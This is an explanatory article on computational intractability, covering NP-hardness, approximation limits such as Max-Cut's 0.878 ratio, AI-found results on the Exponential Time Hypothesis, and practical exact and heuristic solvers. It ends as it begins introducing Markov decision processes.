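# Computational intractability and the use of learned predictors in place of exact optimisation

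## What exact optimisation requires and what makes it infeasible

Optimisation means choosing the best option from a set, such as the shortest delivery route, the cheapest factory schedule or the move most likely to win a game. If the set is finite, a computer can in principle work out the result of every option and keep the best one. For many problems, the set is too large for any computer to check in full, and nobody has found a method that always avoids such a long search. A problem is intractable when no one can solve it exactly within the time and computing power available.

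When exact optimisation is infeasible, people still have to send out lorries and run factories. They use rules of thumb and, increasingly, trained models that estimate from past data which choice will turn out well. Whether such an estimate can sensibly replace the calculation depends on why the calculation is infeasible. The problem may be too large, data may be missing, or tiny errors may grow as the system evolves. Trained models help with these to very different degrees.

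### The calculation and its size

In its general form, exact optimisation means choosing the action with the highest expected value over all possible outcomes. Let $A$ be the set of available actions and $\Omega$ the set of possible outcomes. Write $p(\omega \mid a)$ for the probability that outcome $\omega$ follows action $a$, and $u(\omega)$ for the value of that outcome. The best action is then

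$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} \; \sum_{\omega \in \Omega} p(\omega \mid a)\, u(\omega)$$

The sum weights the value of each outcome by its probability, and "arg max" picks the action with the largest sum. Computing this directly takes one multiplication for every pair of an action and an outcome, and both sets can be enormous. A council deciding which of 50 repairs to fund has $2^{50}$ possible packages, about $10^{15}$. If 50 separate yes-or-no events affect the result, each package also has $2^{50}$ possible outcomes, and the calculation takes about $10^{30}$ multiplications.

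The travelling salesman problem has only the first half of this difficulty, the large number of actions. An instance (one concrete case of the problem) is a list of cities and the distances between them, and the task is to find the shortest round trip that visits each city once. Nothing is uncertain, so the sum in the formula has a single term. With $n$ cities and a fixed starting point, the other $n-1$ cities can be visited in $(n-1)!$ orders. This counts each tour twice, once in each direction, so there are $(n-1)!/2$ different tours.

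Twelve cities have $11!/2$, or 19,958,400, possible tours, which an ordinary computer can check quickly. Stochastic Blog's *Hard problems and heuristic answers* (2026) gives an exact solution for 12 airports on six continents, a tour of 62,741 km. Sixty cities have $59!/2$, or about $7 \times 10^{79}$, possible tours, which is close to common estimates of the number of atoms in the universe. A machine that measured $10^{18}$ tours a second would need about $2 \times 10^{54}$ years to check them all.

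That figure is the cost of one particular method, though, and a poor one. In the early 1960s Richard Bellman, and separately Michael Held and Richard Karp, found a better exact algorithm, meaning a procedure that guarantees the best solution of every instance. Bortin (2026), in *Travelling Salesman via dynamic programming*, derives it in a formal proof development. Let $C(S, j)$ be the length of the shortest route that leaves the starting city, passes through every city in the set $S$ and ends at city $j$, and let $d(i,j)$ be the distance from $i$ to $j$. Then

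$$C(S, j) = \min_{i \in S,\, i \neq j} \big[\, C(S \setminus \{j\},\, i) + d(i, j) \,\big]$$

For each set of cities and each final city $i$, the algorithm keeps only the shortest route, because the order in which the earlier cities were visited does not affect the rest of the trip. For 60 cities this takes about $5 \times 10^{20}$ additions, which the same imaginary machine could do in under ten minutes if it had room for the table of intermediate results. For 100 cities it would need almost 50 million years. The method therefore handles only a few dozen more cities before the running time becomes impractical, and no one has found a fundamentally faster one. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (late October 2026), the best exact algorithms for the problem still take roughly $2^n$ steps.

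### Polynomial time

A problem can have a huge number of options and still be easy to solve exactly. One example is connecting the same 60 cities by the cheapest cable network. There are $60^{58}$ possible networks without a redundant link, or about $10^{103}$, which is far more than the number of tours. To find the cheapest one, you sort the 1,770 possible links by length, then accept them one at a time, skipping any that would close a loop. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster deterministic algorithm in November 2026, whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network.

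Computer scientists therefore sort problems by how the running time of the best algorithm grows with the size of the input. Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, traces this habit to a 1965 paper by Jack Edmonds on matching, the problem of pairing up as many points of a network as possible along its links. The number of possible matchings grows exponentially, but Edmonds's algorithm needed at most about $n^4$ steps for $n$ points, and he called such an algorithm "good". Later theorists formalised this idea as polynomial time, which means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as $n^2$ or $n^4$.

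An algorithm that takes $n^3$ steps needs 216,000 steps for $n = 60$ and 1.7 million for $n = 120$. One that takes $2^n$ steps needs about $10^{18}$ and $10^{36}$, respectively. Faster hardware helps the second algorithm very little. A computer a thousand times faster lets the $n^3$ algorithm handle inputs ten times as large in the same time, but it lets the $2^n$ algorithm increase $n$ by only about ten.

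The test is crude, as Recht stresses. A running time of $n^{1000}$ passes it but is useless. The test also covers every instance, including ones that never arise in practice. This matters for programs such as Concorde, which solves the travelling salesman problem exactly. Concorde starts from a loose description of a tour and adds rules that forbid separate small loops. A modest number of rules is usually enough, but in *TSP instances that require exponentially many subtour elimination constraints*, Vercesi and Buchanan (2026) constructed sets of cities for which the number of necessary rules grows exponentially. Some of these sets are points on a plane with straight-line distances, and Concorde's solving time on them also grows exponentially.

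### Finding, checking and reducing

The theory of computational hardness deals with yes-or-no questions, so "What is the shortest tour?" becomes "Is there a tour shorter than 5,000 km?" Little is lost, because a fast method for answering such questions can also find the shortest length quickly, by repeatedly halving the range of possible lengths. If distances are whole kilometres and the shortest tour is under a million kilometres, 20 questions are enough.

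P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class in which, whenever the answer is yes, there is a solution that a computer can check in polynomial time. *AI's assault on the impossible* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the example of Sudoku, which may take an hour to solve but seconds to check. Similarly, a clerk given a travelling salesman tour can add up its 60 distances and see whether the total is below 5,000 km. To confirm that a tour is the shortest, the clerk would have to rule out all the others, and no one has a quick general way to do that. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P, so that any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

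What ties these problems together is the reduction: a fast procedure that turns any instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. A small example starts from satisfiability, the problem of whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. Take the formula

(x or y or z) and (not x or not y or z) and (not x or y or not z)

Each bracket is a clause, and at least one of its three terms must hold. Three variables allow only eight assignments, so one can try them all. A formula with 300 variables allows about $2 \times 10^{90}$ assignments.

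The target of the reduction is the clique problem. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow illustrates it in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, with an order from the head of Meta to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. The reduction turns the formula into a friendship network with one person for each term in each clause, nine people in all. Two people are friends if they come from different clauses and their terms do not contradict each other. The person for "x" in the first clause is friends with the second clause's "z" but not with its "not x". Six of the 27 pairs from different clauses are contradictory, which leaves 21 friendships.

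Any three people who are all friends must come from three different clauses, and their terms are compatible, so all three terms can be true at once and the formula is satisfied. For example, "x" from the first clause, "z" from the second and "y" from the third are all friends, and setting all three variables to true satisfies the formula. Conversely, any assignment that satisfies the formula makes at least one term true in each clause, and taking one true term from each clause gives three people who are all friends. In the same way, a formula with 300 clauses becomes a network of 900 people, and the formula can be satisfied exactly when 300 of them are all friends. Writing down that network takes little time, so a fast algorithm for finding cliques would also give a fast algorithm for satisfiability.

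A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, which makes it at least as hard as all of them, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that every problem in NP reduces to satisfiability, and a year later Karp showed that 21 well-known problems are NP-complete. By Fortnow's count, tens of thousands of NP-complete problems are now known. The yes-or-no version of the travelling salesman problem is NP-complete, and finding the shortest tour is NP-hard. These labels describe how hard problems are relative to each other, not how long they take to solve. Every NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm if P = NP, but if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem.

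### P versus NP in December 2026

Nobody has proved or disproved that the travelling salesman problem is intractable, and the same is true of satisfiability, cliques and the other problems in the chain.

Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reprints an older list of reasons. The first is that many people have looked for fast algorithms and failed. The second, which its author finds more compelling, is that a fast algorithm for satisfiability would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP. Failed attempts became weaker evidence in October 2026, when an AI-generated proof refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about satisfiability that is stronger than P ≠ NP. Aaronson then lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%.

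He then raised it to 96% because Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026. VP ≠ VNP is the algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP and concerns calculations that use only addition and multiplication. Two days after the releases, Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that for the first time he felt a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. He was most struck by another OpenAI proof, which established the minimum rate at which the work needed to multiply matrices grows with their size. He had never expected a lower limit of that kind to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

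Fortnow, by contrast, wrote in Computational Complexity on 3 December that he believes P ≠ NP but that he will not see a proof in his lifetime, from a human or a machine. A proof would have to show that every conceivable efficient algorithm fails, including every possible setting of the weights in a neural network, and in his view no one has a good approach to that. He doesn't think the algebraic result supplies one either. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), he points out that algebraic calculations may be much weaker than general ones, so a method for proving the limits of algebraic calculations might not work on general ones. One reader replied to the December post that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematics in months, and that few people would bet on what centuries of mathematics cannot do. The autumn's results support the reader's point about pace but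 don't answer Fortnow's objection that no one has a good approach.

Whether P equals NP may matter less for planning a route than the problem's fame suggests. Fortnow notes that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, and that programs and neural networks could still do well on the instances people care about if P ≠ NP.

### Three obstacles

People also call a problem "impossible to calculate" for two reasons other than the number of possibilities, and they often don't distinguish between the three.

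The travelling salesman problem is hard only because there are *too many possibilities*. All the distances are known, and small errors in them have small effects. If every distance is off by at most 1%, the tour that looks shortest is at most about 2% longer than the true shortest tour. Enough computing power would solve any given instance, but under a $2^n$ algorithm each extra city doubles the running time.

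*Missing information* is a different kind of obstacle. If someone tosses a coin, covers it and offers a bet, the calculation takes one line, and a faster computer cannot improve on it because the data don't show how the coin landed. If the probabilities are known, the formula for $a^*$ still gives the best bet, though that bet will often lose. If they are unknown, an estimate must replace $p(\omega \mid a)$. Looking at the coin would help, but more computing power helps only where data already collected contain the answer and no one has worked it out.

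The third obstacle is *sensitivity to small errors in the starting data*. One example is a rule that takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, drops the whole-number part, and repeats. The rule involves no chance, but a starting value of 0.3 gives 0.20 after 18 steps, while 0.300001 gives 0.46. Because the error doubles at each step, a starting error of one millionth makes the forecast useless after about 20 steps, and a measurement a thousand times more accurate extends the forecast by only ten steps. More computing power can remove rounding errors from the calculation, but not the error in the original measurement.

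More computing power therefore removes only the first obstacle, and only for problems up to a certain size. Many real decisions, including those in financial markets, involve all three obstacles at once.

### Heuristics, approximations and learned predictors

When exact optimisation is infeasible, the simplest replacement is a heuristic, a procedure that usually gives good solutions but does not guarantee the best one or, in most cases, any fixed level of quality. "Always drive to the nearest city you have not yet visited" is a heuristic for the travelling salesman problem. It takes a fraction of a second for 60 cities, but it sometimes leaves a remote city until last, which adds a long detour. Stochastic Blog describes three heuristics run on its 12 airports, with varying success. Because the exact answer was available there, one can calculate each heuristic's optimality gap, the percentage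 by which its solution is worse than the best one.

An approximation algorithm has a guaranteed approximation ratio, which is the worst-case ratio between the value of the solution it finds and the value of the best one. The cable network from earlier can be used to build such an algorithm for the shortest tour, provided that a direct trip is never longer than a detour. Removing one link from the shortest tour leaves a network that connects all the cities, so the shortest network cannot be longer than the shortest tour. A walk around the shortest network that uses each link twice is therefore at most twice as long as the shortest tour. Skipping cities already visited turns this walk into a tour and cannot lengthen it. The algorithm thus has an approximation ratio of 2, and it runs in polynomial time without any knowledge of the shortest tour. The length of the network is also a lower bound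 on the length of the shortest tour, so comparing *any* tour with it bounds that tour's optimality gap.

A learned predictor is a model fitted to data that estimates an outcome, a value or a good choice without calculating it in full. For example, a developer might train one on thousands of solved tours to score each city as the next stop on a new map. Used this way, it is a heuristic learned from examples instead of written by a programmer, and like other heuristics it normally carries no guarantee. It can replace a search that would take too long, and it can estimate the probabilities in the formula if past cases contain a pattern relevant to the new one. It cannot determine how the covered coin landed, and its estimates for the doubling rule go wrong after about 20 steps if its input is accurate to one part in a million.

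## What proofs of hardness rule out and what they leave open

Even if P ≠ NP, NP-hardness only rules out a polynomial-time algorithm that solves *every* instance exactly. An algorithm may still solve nearly all the instances a company meets, guarantee a solution close to the best one, or take exponential time but run fast enough at the sizes that matter. So the NP-hardness of routing, scheduling or packing doesn't show that exact methods cannot work and machine learning is necessary, as people who propose trained models for these problems often argue. A trained model doesn't solve every instance exactly either, so hardness is no reason to prefer it to an older method with the same limitation.

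In *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025), Fortnow treats NP-completeness as a starting point for trying other approaches, because software now often solves practical instances of satisfiability or the travelling salesman problem, or comes close. He recalls a 1979 textbook cartoon whose implied lesson was to give up. In it, an employee who has found no fast algorithm tells his boss that a crowd of famous computer scientists has failed as well.

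### Guaranteed approximations

MAX-3SAT is the problem of satisfying as many clauses of a formula as possible, where every clause has three terms with different variables. If you set each variable to true or false by tossing a fair coin, a clause fails only if all three of its terms are false, which happens with probability 1/8. This method therefore satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average, whatever the formula.

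Some assignment must do at least as well as the average, and a simple procedure finds one without relying on luck. Take the earlier formula

(x or y or z) and (not x or not y or z) and (not x or y or not z)

Setting each variable by a coin toss satisfies 21/8, or 2.625, of the formula's three clauses on average. Setting x to true satisfies the first clause and leaves two undecided terms in each of the other two, so the average becomes 1 + 3/4 + 3/4 = 2.5. Setting x to false gives 3/4 + 1 + 1 = 2.75. The procedure therefore picks false, then compares the two values of y in the same way and picks true, which satisfies all three clauses. Choosing the better value at each step never lowers the average, so the final assignment always satisfies at least 7/8 of the clauses. For maximisation problems the approximation ratio is at most 1, and here it is 7/8.

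Johan Håstad proved in the late 1990s that it is NP-hard to guarantee satisfying any fixed fraction of the clauses above 7/8, even for formulas in which one assignment satisfies every clause. An ordinary reduction might turn an unsatisfiable formula into one whose best assignment misses a single clause, which an approximate answer could not reveal. Håstad's reduction turns every satisfiable formula into one whose clauses can all be satisfied at once, and every unsatisfiable formula into one where no assignment satisfies much more than 7/8 of them. An algorithm that guaranteed 88% could distinguish these cases and so solve satisfiability. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can do noticeably better than coin tosses in the worst case.

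Other problems reward more ingenuity. Max-Cut is the problem of splitting a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. An engineer faces it when assigning two radio channels to transmitters, some pairs of which interfere. Coin tosses separate half the links on average. In the 1990s Michel Goemans and David Williamson raised the guarantee to about 0.878 by first solving an easier problem. Their algorithm gives each point $i$ of the network an arrow $v_i$ of length 1 in a space of many dimensions, and chooses the arrows to maximise

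$$\sum_{\text{links } ij} \frac{1 - v_i \cdot v_j}{2}$$

An actual split corresponds to arrows that all point in one of two opposite directions. A link between the groups then adds 1 to the sum and a link within a group adds 0. Since the arrows may also point in other directions, the maximum sum is at least as large as the best cut. Finding this maximum is a semidefinite programme, a kind of problem that computers can solve in polynomial time to any desired accuracy.

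To turn the arrows back into two groups, the algorithm slices the space at random through the origin and puts the points on each side of the slice into one group. Two arrows at an angle $\theta$ end up on different sides with probability $\theta/\pi$, while their link added $(1-\cos\theta)/2$ to the sum. The guarantee is the smallest possible ratio of these two quantities:

$$\alpha_{GW} = \min_{0 < \theta \le \pi} \frac{\theta/\pi}{(1-\cos\theta)/2} \approx 0.878$$

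The minimum occurs at about 134 degrees, where the slice separates the points with probability 0.742 and the link adds 0.845 to the sum. For three transmitters that all interfere with one another, the best arrows are 120 degrees apart and the sum is 2.25. A slice separates each pair with probability 2/3, so it cuts two links on average, which is the maximum possible.

For decades nobody knew whether an algorithm could beat 0.878. The best NP-hardness result excluded only ratios above 16/17, or about 0.941, according to *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026). If true, the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, would close the gap between these figures. In a unique game, each point of a network receives one of $k$ colours, and each link has a rule under which the colour at either end permits exactly one colour at the other. If some colouring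 obeys every rule, it is easy to find by trying each colour for one point and following the links. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes hard when a few violations are unavoidable. With enough colours, it would be NP-hard even to distinguish networks where some colouring obeys 99% of the rules from networks where no colouring obeys more than 1%.

Khot and three colleagues later showed that, under this conjecture, 0.878 is the best possible ratio for Max-Cut. Prasad Raghavendra extended the result to every constraint satisfaction problem, in which one chooses values to satisfy as many local rules as possible. According to *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (Buhai, Ghoshal and colleagues, 2026), the algorithm in each case solves a semidefinite programme and rounds its solution at random.

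On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture, found by one of its models and checked in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years. She noted that the release also contains NP-hardness proofs for Max-Cut and all constraint satisfaction problems that do not rely on the conjecture. If P ≠ NP, this settles the question about Max-Cut, and no polynomial-time algorithm guarantees more than 0.878 of the maximum cut on every network.

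The same proof strengthens results that researchers had derived from the conjecture. Coin tosses satisfy a one-term clause only half the time, so formulas that mix short and long clauses are harder to approximate. In *No polynomial-time 7/8-approximation algorithm for MAX SAT, assuming UGC and P≠NP*, Brakensiek, Huang and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT 6 Astra to find mixed formulas on which no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a ratio of 0.8734. The best proven ratio for an algorithm on such formulas is 0.7968, so a better algorithm may exist. Raghavendra's general method would come arbitrarily close to the best achievable ratio, but Brakensiek and colleagues call it far from practical because it amounts to trying a huge family of rounding rules.

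All these limits concern the worst-case network or formula, and knowing something about the instances can raise the guarantee. If no transmitter interferes with more than $d$ others, an algorithm by Buhai and colleagues guarantees a ratio that exceeds 0.878 by an amount roughly proportional to $1/d$. It starts from the same arrows and random slice, but shifts each point slightly towards the side that would cut more links to its neighbours. They also proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can improve much on this gain, again under the Unique Games Conjecture and an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP.

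NP-hard problems differ enormously in how closely an algorithm can approximate them. Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell showed in the 1990s that polynomial-time algorithms can find a tour of points on a plane whose length is within 1%, or any other fixed percentage, of the shortest. But in a network of $n$ people, it is NP-hard to guarantee finding a group of mutual friends even $1/n^{0.99}$ times the size of the largest, a guarantee barely better than that from naming one person. Both problems are NP-hard, so a planner cannot tell from that label alone how much quality a fast algorithm must give up.

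### Inputs of practical size

Hardness results describe how running time grows as inputs become very large. An algorithm that takes $1.01^n$ steps is exponential, but it needs only about 21,000 steps for $n = 1{,}000$. The running time of many exact algorithms also grows exponentially only in one feature of the instance, and that feature is often small.

One example is Vertex Cover, the task of choosing at most $k$ points of a network so that every link has at least one chosen end. A company faces this problem when it wants to monitor all its cables from a few junctions. If a link is not yet covered, one of its two ends must be in the solution, so the algorithm tries both and repeats this step until it has made $k$ choices. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, gives the running time as $2^k$ multiplied by a fixed power of the size of the network. With $k = 20$ there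 are about a million branches regardless of the network's size, so a company with 20 monitors can solve the problem exactly even though Vertex Cover is NP-hard.

Until October 2026, answers to how fast the exponential part must grow usually rested on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. Under this hypothesis, there is a constant $\varepsilon > 0$ such that no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula with $n$ variables in $2^{\varepsilon n}$ steps. 3-SAT is satisfiability with at most three terms per clause. Earlier algorithms were consistent with the hypothesis. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) cites one from 1985 that takes about $1.618^n$ steps, or $2^{0.69n}$, which is much faster than trying all $2^n$ assignments but still exponential.

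Models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis independently. According to Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm on 16 October without human input. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of both algorithms as

$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

The $O$ hides a constant factor. As $n$ grows, $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of $n$, which contradicts the hypothesis. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, reports that the version of OpenAI's bound checked in Lean has $(\log\log n)^2$ instead of $\log\log n$, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

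The fraction shrinks very slowly. With base-2 logarithms, it is still 0.97 for a million variables. Even if the hidden constant were 1, the new algorithms would overtake the 1985 algorithm only beyond about $2^{86}$ variables, and the real constant is far larger.

*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) attributes the slow improvement to the structure of Anthropic's method. The method turns the formula into a sum over a network of $K$ tables, each pair of which shares a string of bits, and simplifies that network in levels. Each further level squares $K$ and divides the exponent per shared bit by about $\sqrt{2}$. Halving that exponent therefore takes two levels and raises $K$ to the fourth power, and only gigantic formulas can produce a network that large.

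*OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, by the computer scientist Stefan Szeider, uses the parameters in OpenAI's paper to show when its algorithm is just an exhaustive search. The version with the running time above is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. A second version is an exhaustive search below $2^{10^{10}}$ variables. On any formula that fits in a computer's memory, OpenAI's algorithm is therefore no faster than trying every assignment.

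The refutation does not yet matter for practical work such as factory scheduling. For general 3-SAT, Majdoddin estimates that Anthropic's algorithm would overtake the best earlier ones at about $2^{2.2 \times 10^{12}}$ variables, and that improvements to its details would lower this to $2^{8.6 \times 10^9}$. He also proved that, in his cost model, no algorithm in a broad class built on the same plan can overtake the earlier ones below about $2^{6000}$ variables, so better engineering will not close the gap to practical sizes.

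The consequences are larger for theorists, because hundreds of results have the form "if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, this problem cannot be solved faster than that". All of these results have lost their premise, and some of the lower bounds are now known to be false. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists Vertex Cover and Independent Set (the search for a large group of points with no links between them) among the problems to which the 3-SAT speedup carries over. Other lower bounds may still be true. For problems in which the chosen points must form a connected network, a natural translation into satisfiability needs about $n \log n$ variables, which is too many for the new algorithms to disprove the bound.

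Brunner and colleagues propose basing the rest on an older assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt from 1990. It states that, for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, no algorithm solves every formula of length $L$ in $2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps. An exponent such as $n^{0.99}$ would refute this, but the new exponent would not, because $\sqrt{\log n}$ grows more slowly than any power of $n$. Most of the old bounds still hold with a slightly smaller exponent. In the table, $2^{o(n)}$ means the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of $n$.

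| Problem | Ruled out under the refuted hypothesis | Ruled out under the Satisfiability Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT with $n$ variables | $2^{o(n)}$ | $2^{O(n^{1-\varepsilon})}$ |
| Vertex Cover or Independent Set with $n$ points | $2^{o(n)}$ | $2^{O(n^{1-\varepsilon})}$ |
| Shortest tour of $n$ points on a plane | $2^{o(\sqrt{n})}$ | $2^{O(n^{1/2-\varepsilon})}$ |

A stronger conjecture about formulas with longer clauses, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, was disproved at the same time. Theorists had used it to argue that some polynomial-time algorithms are close to the best possible, including the standard $n^2$ method for counting the fewest edits needed to turn one text into another. Brunner and colleagues point out that a version of the hypothesis for clauses of unlimited length is still open.

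Other bounds can rest on assumptions that are not about satisfiability. To find $k$ mutual friends among $n$ people, one can test every group of $k$, which takes about $n^k$ steps. Many theorists assume that no algorithm can keep the power of $n$ fixed as $k$ grows. Molter shows that many of the old bounds follow from this assumption in nearly their original form, and he uses it to prove seven new ones. These repairs are not needed for NP-hardness itself or the limits on approximation, because both hold whenever P ≠ NP.

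### Typical instances

The instances that arise in practice usually have structure, and modern exact solvers exploit it. For satisfiability the main technique is clause learning, which dates from the 1990s. A solver tentatively sets one variable at a time and works out what each setting forces. Suppose that the formula contains the clauses

(not a or not x or y), (not x or z), (not y or not z)

and that the solver has set a, b and c to true. It now tries x = true. The first clause forces y to be true, the second forces z to be true, and the third clause fails. A simple search would undo x and carry on, and it might run into the same contradiction again for every other combination of b and c.

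A clause-learning solver instead traces the contradiction back to its causes. Only a and x contributed to it, so the solver adds the clause (not a or not x) to the formula. It then jumps back to its decision about a, discards its choices for b and c, and sets x to false. With 30 irrelevant variables in place of b and c, that one clause could save a billion repetitions. In a long run, solvers learn millions of such clauses, delete those that prove useless, and favour variables involved in recent contradictions. Engineers use these solvers to check computer chips, with formulas that can contain more than a million variables.

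Solvers that use clause learning can also prove that a problem has no solution. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek asked whether one can colour the whole numbers red and blue so that no three numbers with $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$ all have the same colour. Their solver found such a colouring for the numbers up to 7,824 and proved that none exists up to 7,825. There are about $10^{2355}$ ways to colour 7,825 numbers, but the solver needed only about two days on 800 processor cores.

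For problems with costs and quantities, the corresponding technique is branch-and-bound with cutting planes. Suppose a council is considering three repairs, each worth £1 million, but any two of them need the same crew, so it can fund only one. The variables $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ each equal 1 if the council funds that repair and 0 if it doesn't. The rules are $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$, $x_1 + x_3 \le 1$ and $x_2 + x_3 \le 1$. The solver first allows fractions, which turns the task into a linear programme, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. The best fractional plan funds half of each repair and is worth £1.5 million. No real plan can be worth more, so this is an upper bound.

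The solver then looks for a cutting plane, an extra constraint that every feasible whole-number plan satisfies and the fractional plan violates. Adding the cut $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 \le 1$ lowers the bound to £1 million. Funding any single repair reaches that value, so it is optimal. When the solver finds no useful cut, it branches by calculating a new bound for each of the cases $x_1 = 0$ and $x_1 = 1$. It can discard a branch as soon as the branch's bound is no better than a plan it has already found. Good cuts and a good early plan can eliminate almost the entire tree of cases.

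Concorde, the travelling salesman program described earlier, works this way, and its rules against small separate loops are cutting planes. In 2006 David Applegate, William Cook and colleagues used it to prove that a tour through 85,900 points was the shortest possible. The points came from the design of a computer chip and allow about $10^{386{,}500}$ different tours. The proof took roughly 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines. The tour still held the record for number of points in 2025, when Cook and others found a walking route between 81,998 bars in South Korea and proved that no route is shorter.

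For larger instances, heuristics can find very good tours without proving them optimal. On a map of 1.9 million towns and other places around the world, Keld Helsgaun's heuristic found a tour less than 0.05% longer than a lower bound calculated with Concorde. The heuristic is an elaborate form of local search that repeatedly replaces a few links of a tour with shorter ones.

A method that works well on one family of instances can do badly on another. Concorde's solving time, for example, grows exponentially on Vercesi and Buchanan's sets of points. Clause-learning solvers have similar trouble with the pigeonhole formula, which encodes the obviously impossible task of putting $n+1$ pigeons into $n$ holes with no two sharing. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that every refutation by the kind of step used in clause learning is exponentially long. The theorem does not depend on P ≠ NP, so a plain clause-learning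 solver is provably slow on these formulas. A program that can count, or use the fact that the pigeons are interchangeable, handles them easily.

Random formulas show most clearly how difficulty can vary within a single NP-complete problem. In these formulas, each clause contains three variables chosen at random, and each variable is negated with probability 1/2. In experiments from 1992, David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque found that both the chance of a solution and the difficulty of the search depend mainly on the number of clauses per variable. When there are few clauses per variable, almost every formula has a solution and a solver finds one quickly. When there are many, almost no formula has a solution, and contradictions appear early in the search. The hardest formulas are between these extremes, near the point where about half have a solution. Later calculations by physicists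 put that point at about 4.27 clauses per variable.

The average number of solutions gives a rough upper limit for this threshold. Each of the $2^n$ assignments satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, so a formula with $m$ clauses has $2^n (7/8)^m$ solutions on average. This average falls below 1 when $m/n$ exceeds $\ln 2 / \ln(8/7)$, or about 5.19, and beyond that point nearly all large formulas are unsatisfiable. The true threshold is lower because a few formulas with very many solutions inflate the average.

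In 2002, Marc Mézard, Giorgio Parisi and Riccardo Zecchina used a method from statistical physics to solve random formulas with a million variables and 4.2 clauses per variable. Near 4.27 clauses per variable, an exact solver can fail to prove in a reasonable time that a random formula has no solution, even with fewer than a thousand variables. Chip designers' formulas with a million variables are often easier than these small random ones, because their structure lets one learned clause eliminate a huge number of cases.

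### What to try before training a model

A problem that looks NP-hard may not need a learned method, so the first step is to examine its instances. Some belong to an easy special case. A planner who needs the cheapest cable network, not the shortest tour, can find it in a fraction of a second by sorting the links. Even if the problem is hard in general, it may be possible to solve the instances exactly, either because they are small or because an algorithm's running time is exponential only in some small feature of them, such as the 20 monitors in Vertex Cover.

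Otherwise, the planner should run a good general solver on real past instances, with the time limit the job allows. A satisfiability solver suits problems that consist mainly of logical rules, and branch-and-bound suits those with costs and quantities. A branch-and-bound solver is useful even if it doesn't finish. Suppose after ten minutes it has found a factory schedule costing £103,000 and proved that no schedule can cost less than £101,000. The schedule is then at most 2% more expensive than the best one, and the company can decide whether a better schedule would be worth the extra computing time.

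If the solver is too slow or its gap stays large, the next options are approximation algorithms and local search. Local search usually finds better solutions, but only the approximation algorithm guarantees a limit on how bad the solution can be. A planner can often combine the two with little extra computation by starting local search from the approximation algorithm's solution and keeping only improvements, which preserves the guarantee. A learned solver has to beat this combination on the same instances and within the same time, including training time.

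## Planning many steps ahead and the learned value function

A delivery tour or a factory schedule is a single decision with many parts, but people often make decisions in sequence. A manager services a machine this week, sees how it runs, and decides again next week. Each choice changes the options and risks that follow, so a full plan needs an action for every possible sequence of outcomes. If each week brings two options and two possible outcomes, a ten-week plan needs an action for each of 1,023 histories of outcomes, which gives $2^{1023}$ possible plans, or about $10^{308}$.

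### States, values and the Bellman equation

Many of those histories leave the manager in the same position, so a planner can treat them as one. A Markov decision process does this by representing each position as a state. It consists of a set $S$ of states, a set $A$ of actions, the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and the expected reward $R(s,a)$. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything in the past that affects the future. A reward $t$ steps away counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as a reward today, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and its value function gives the expected total discounted reward from each state.

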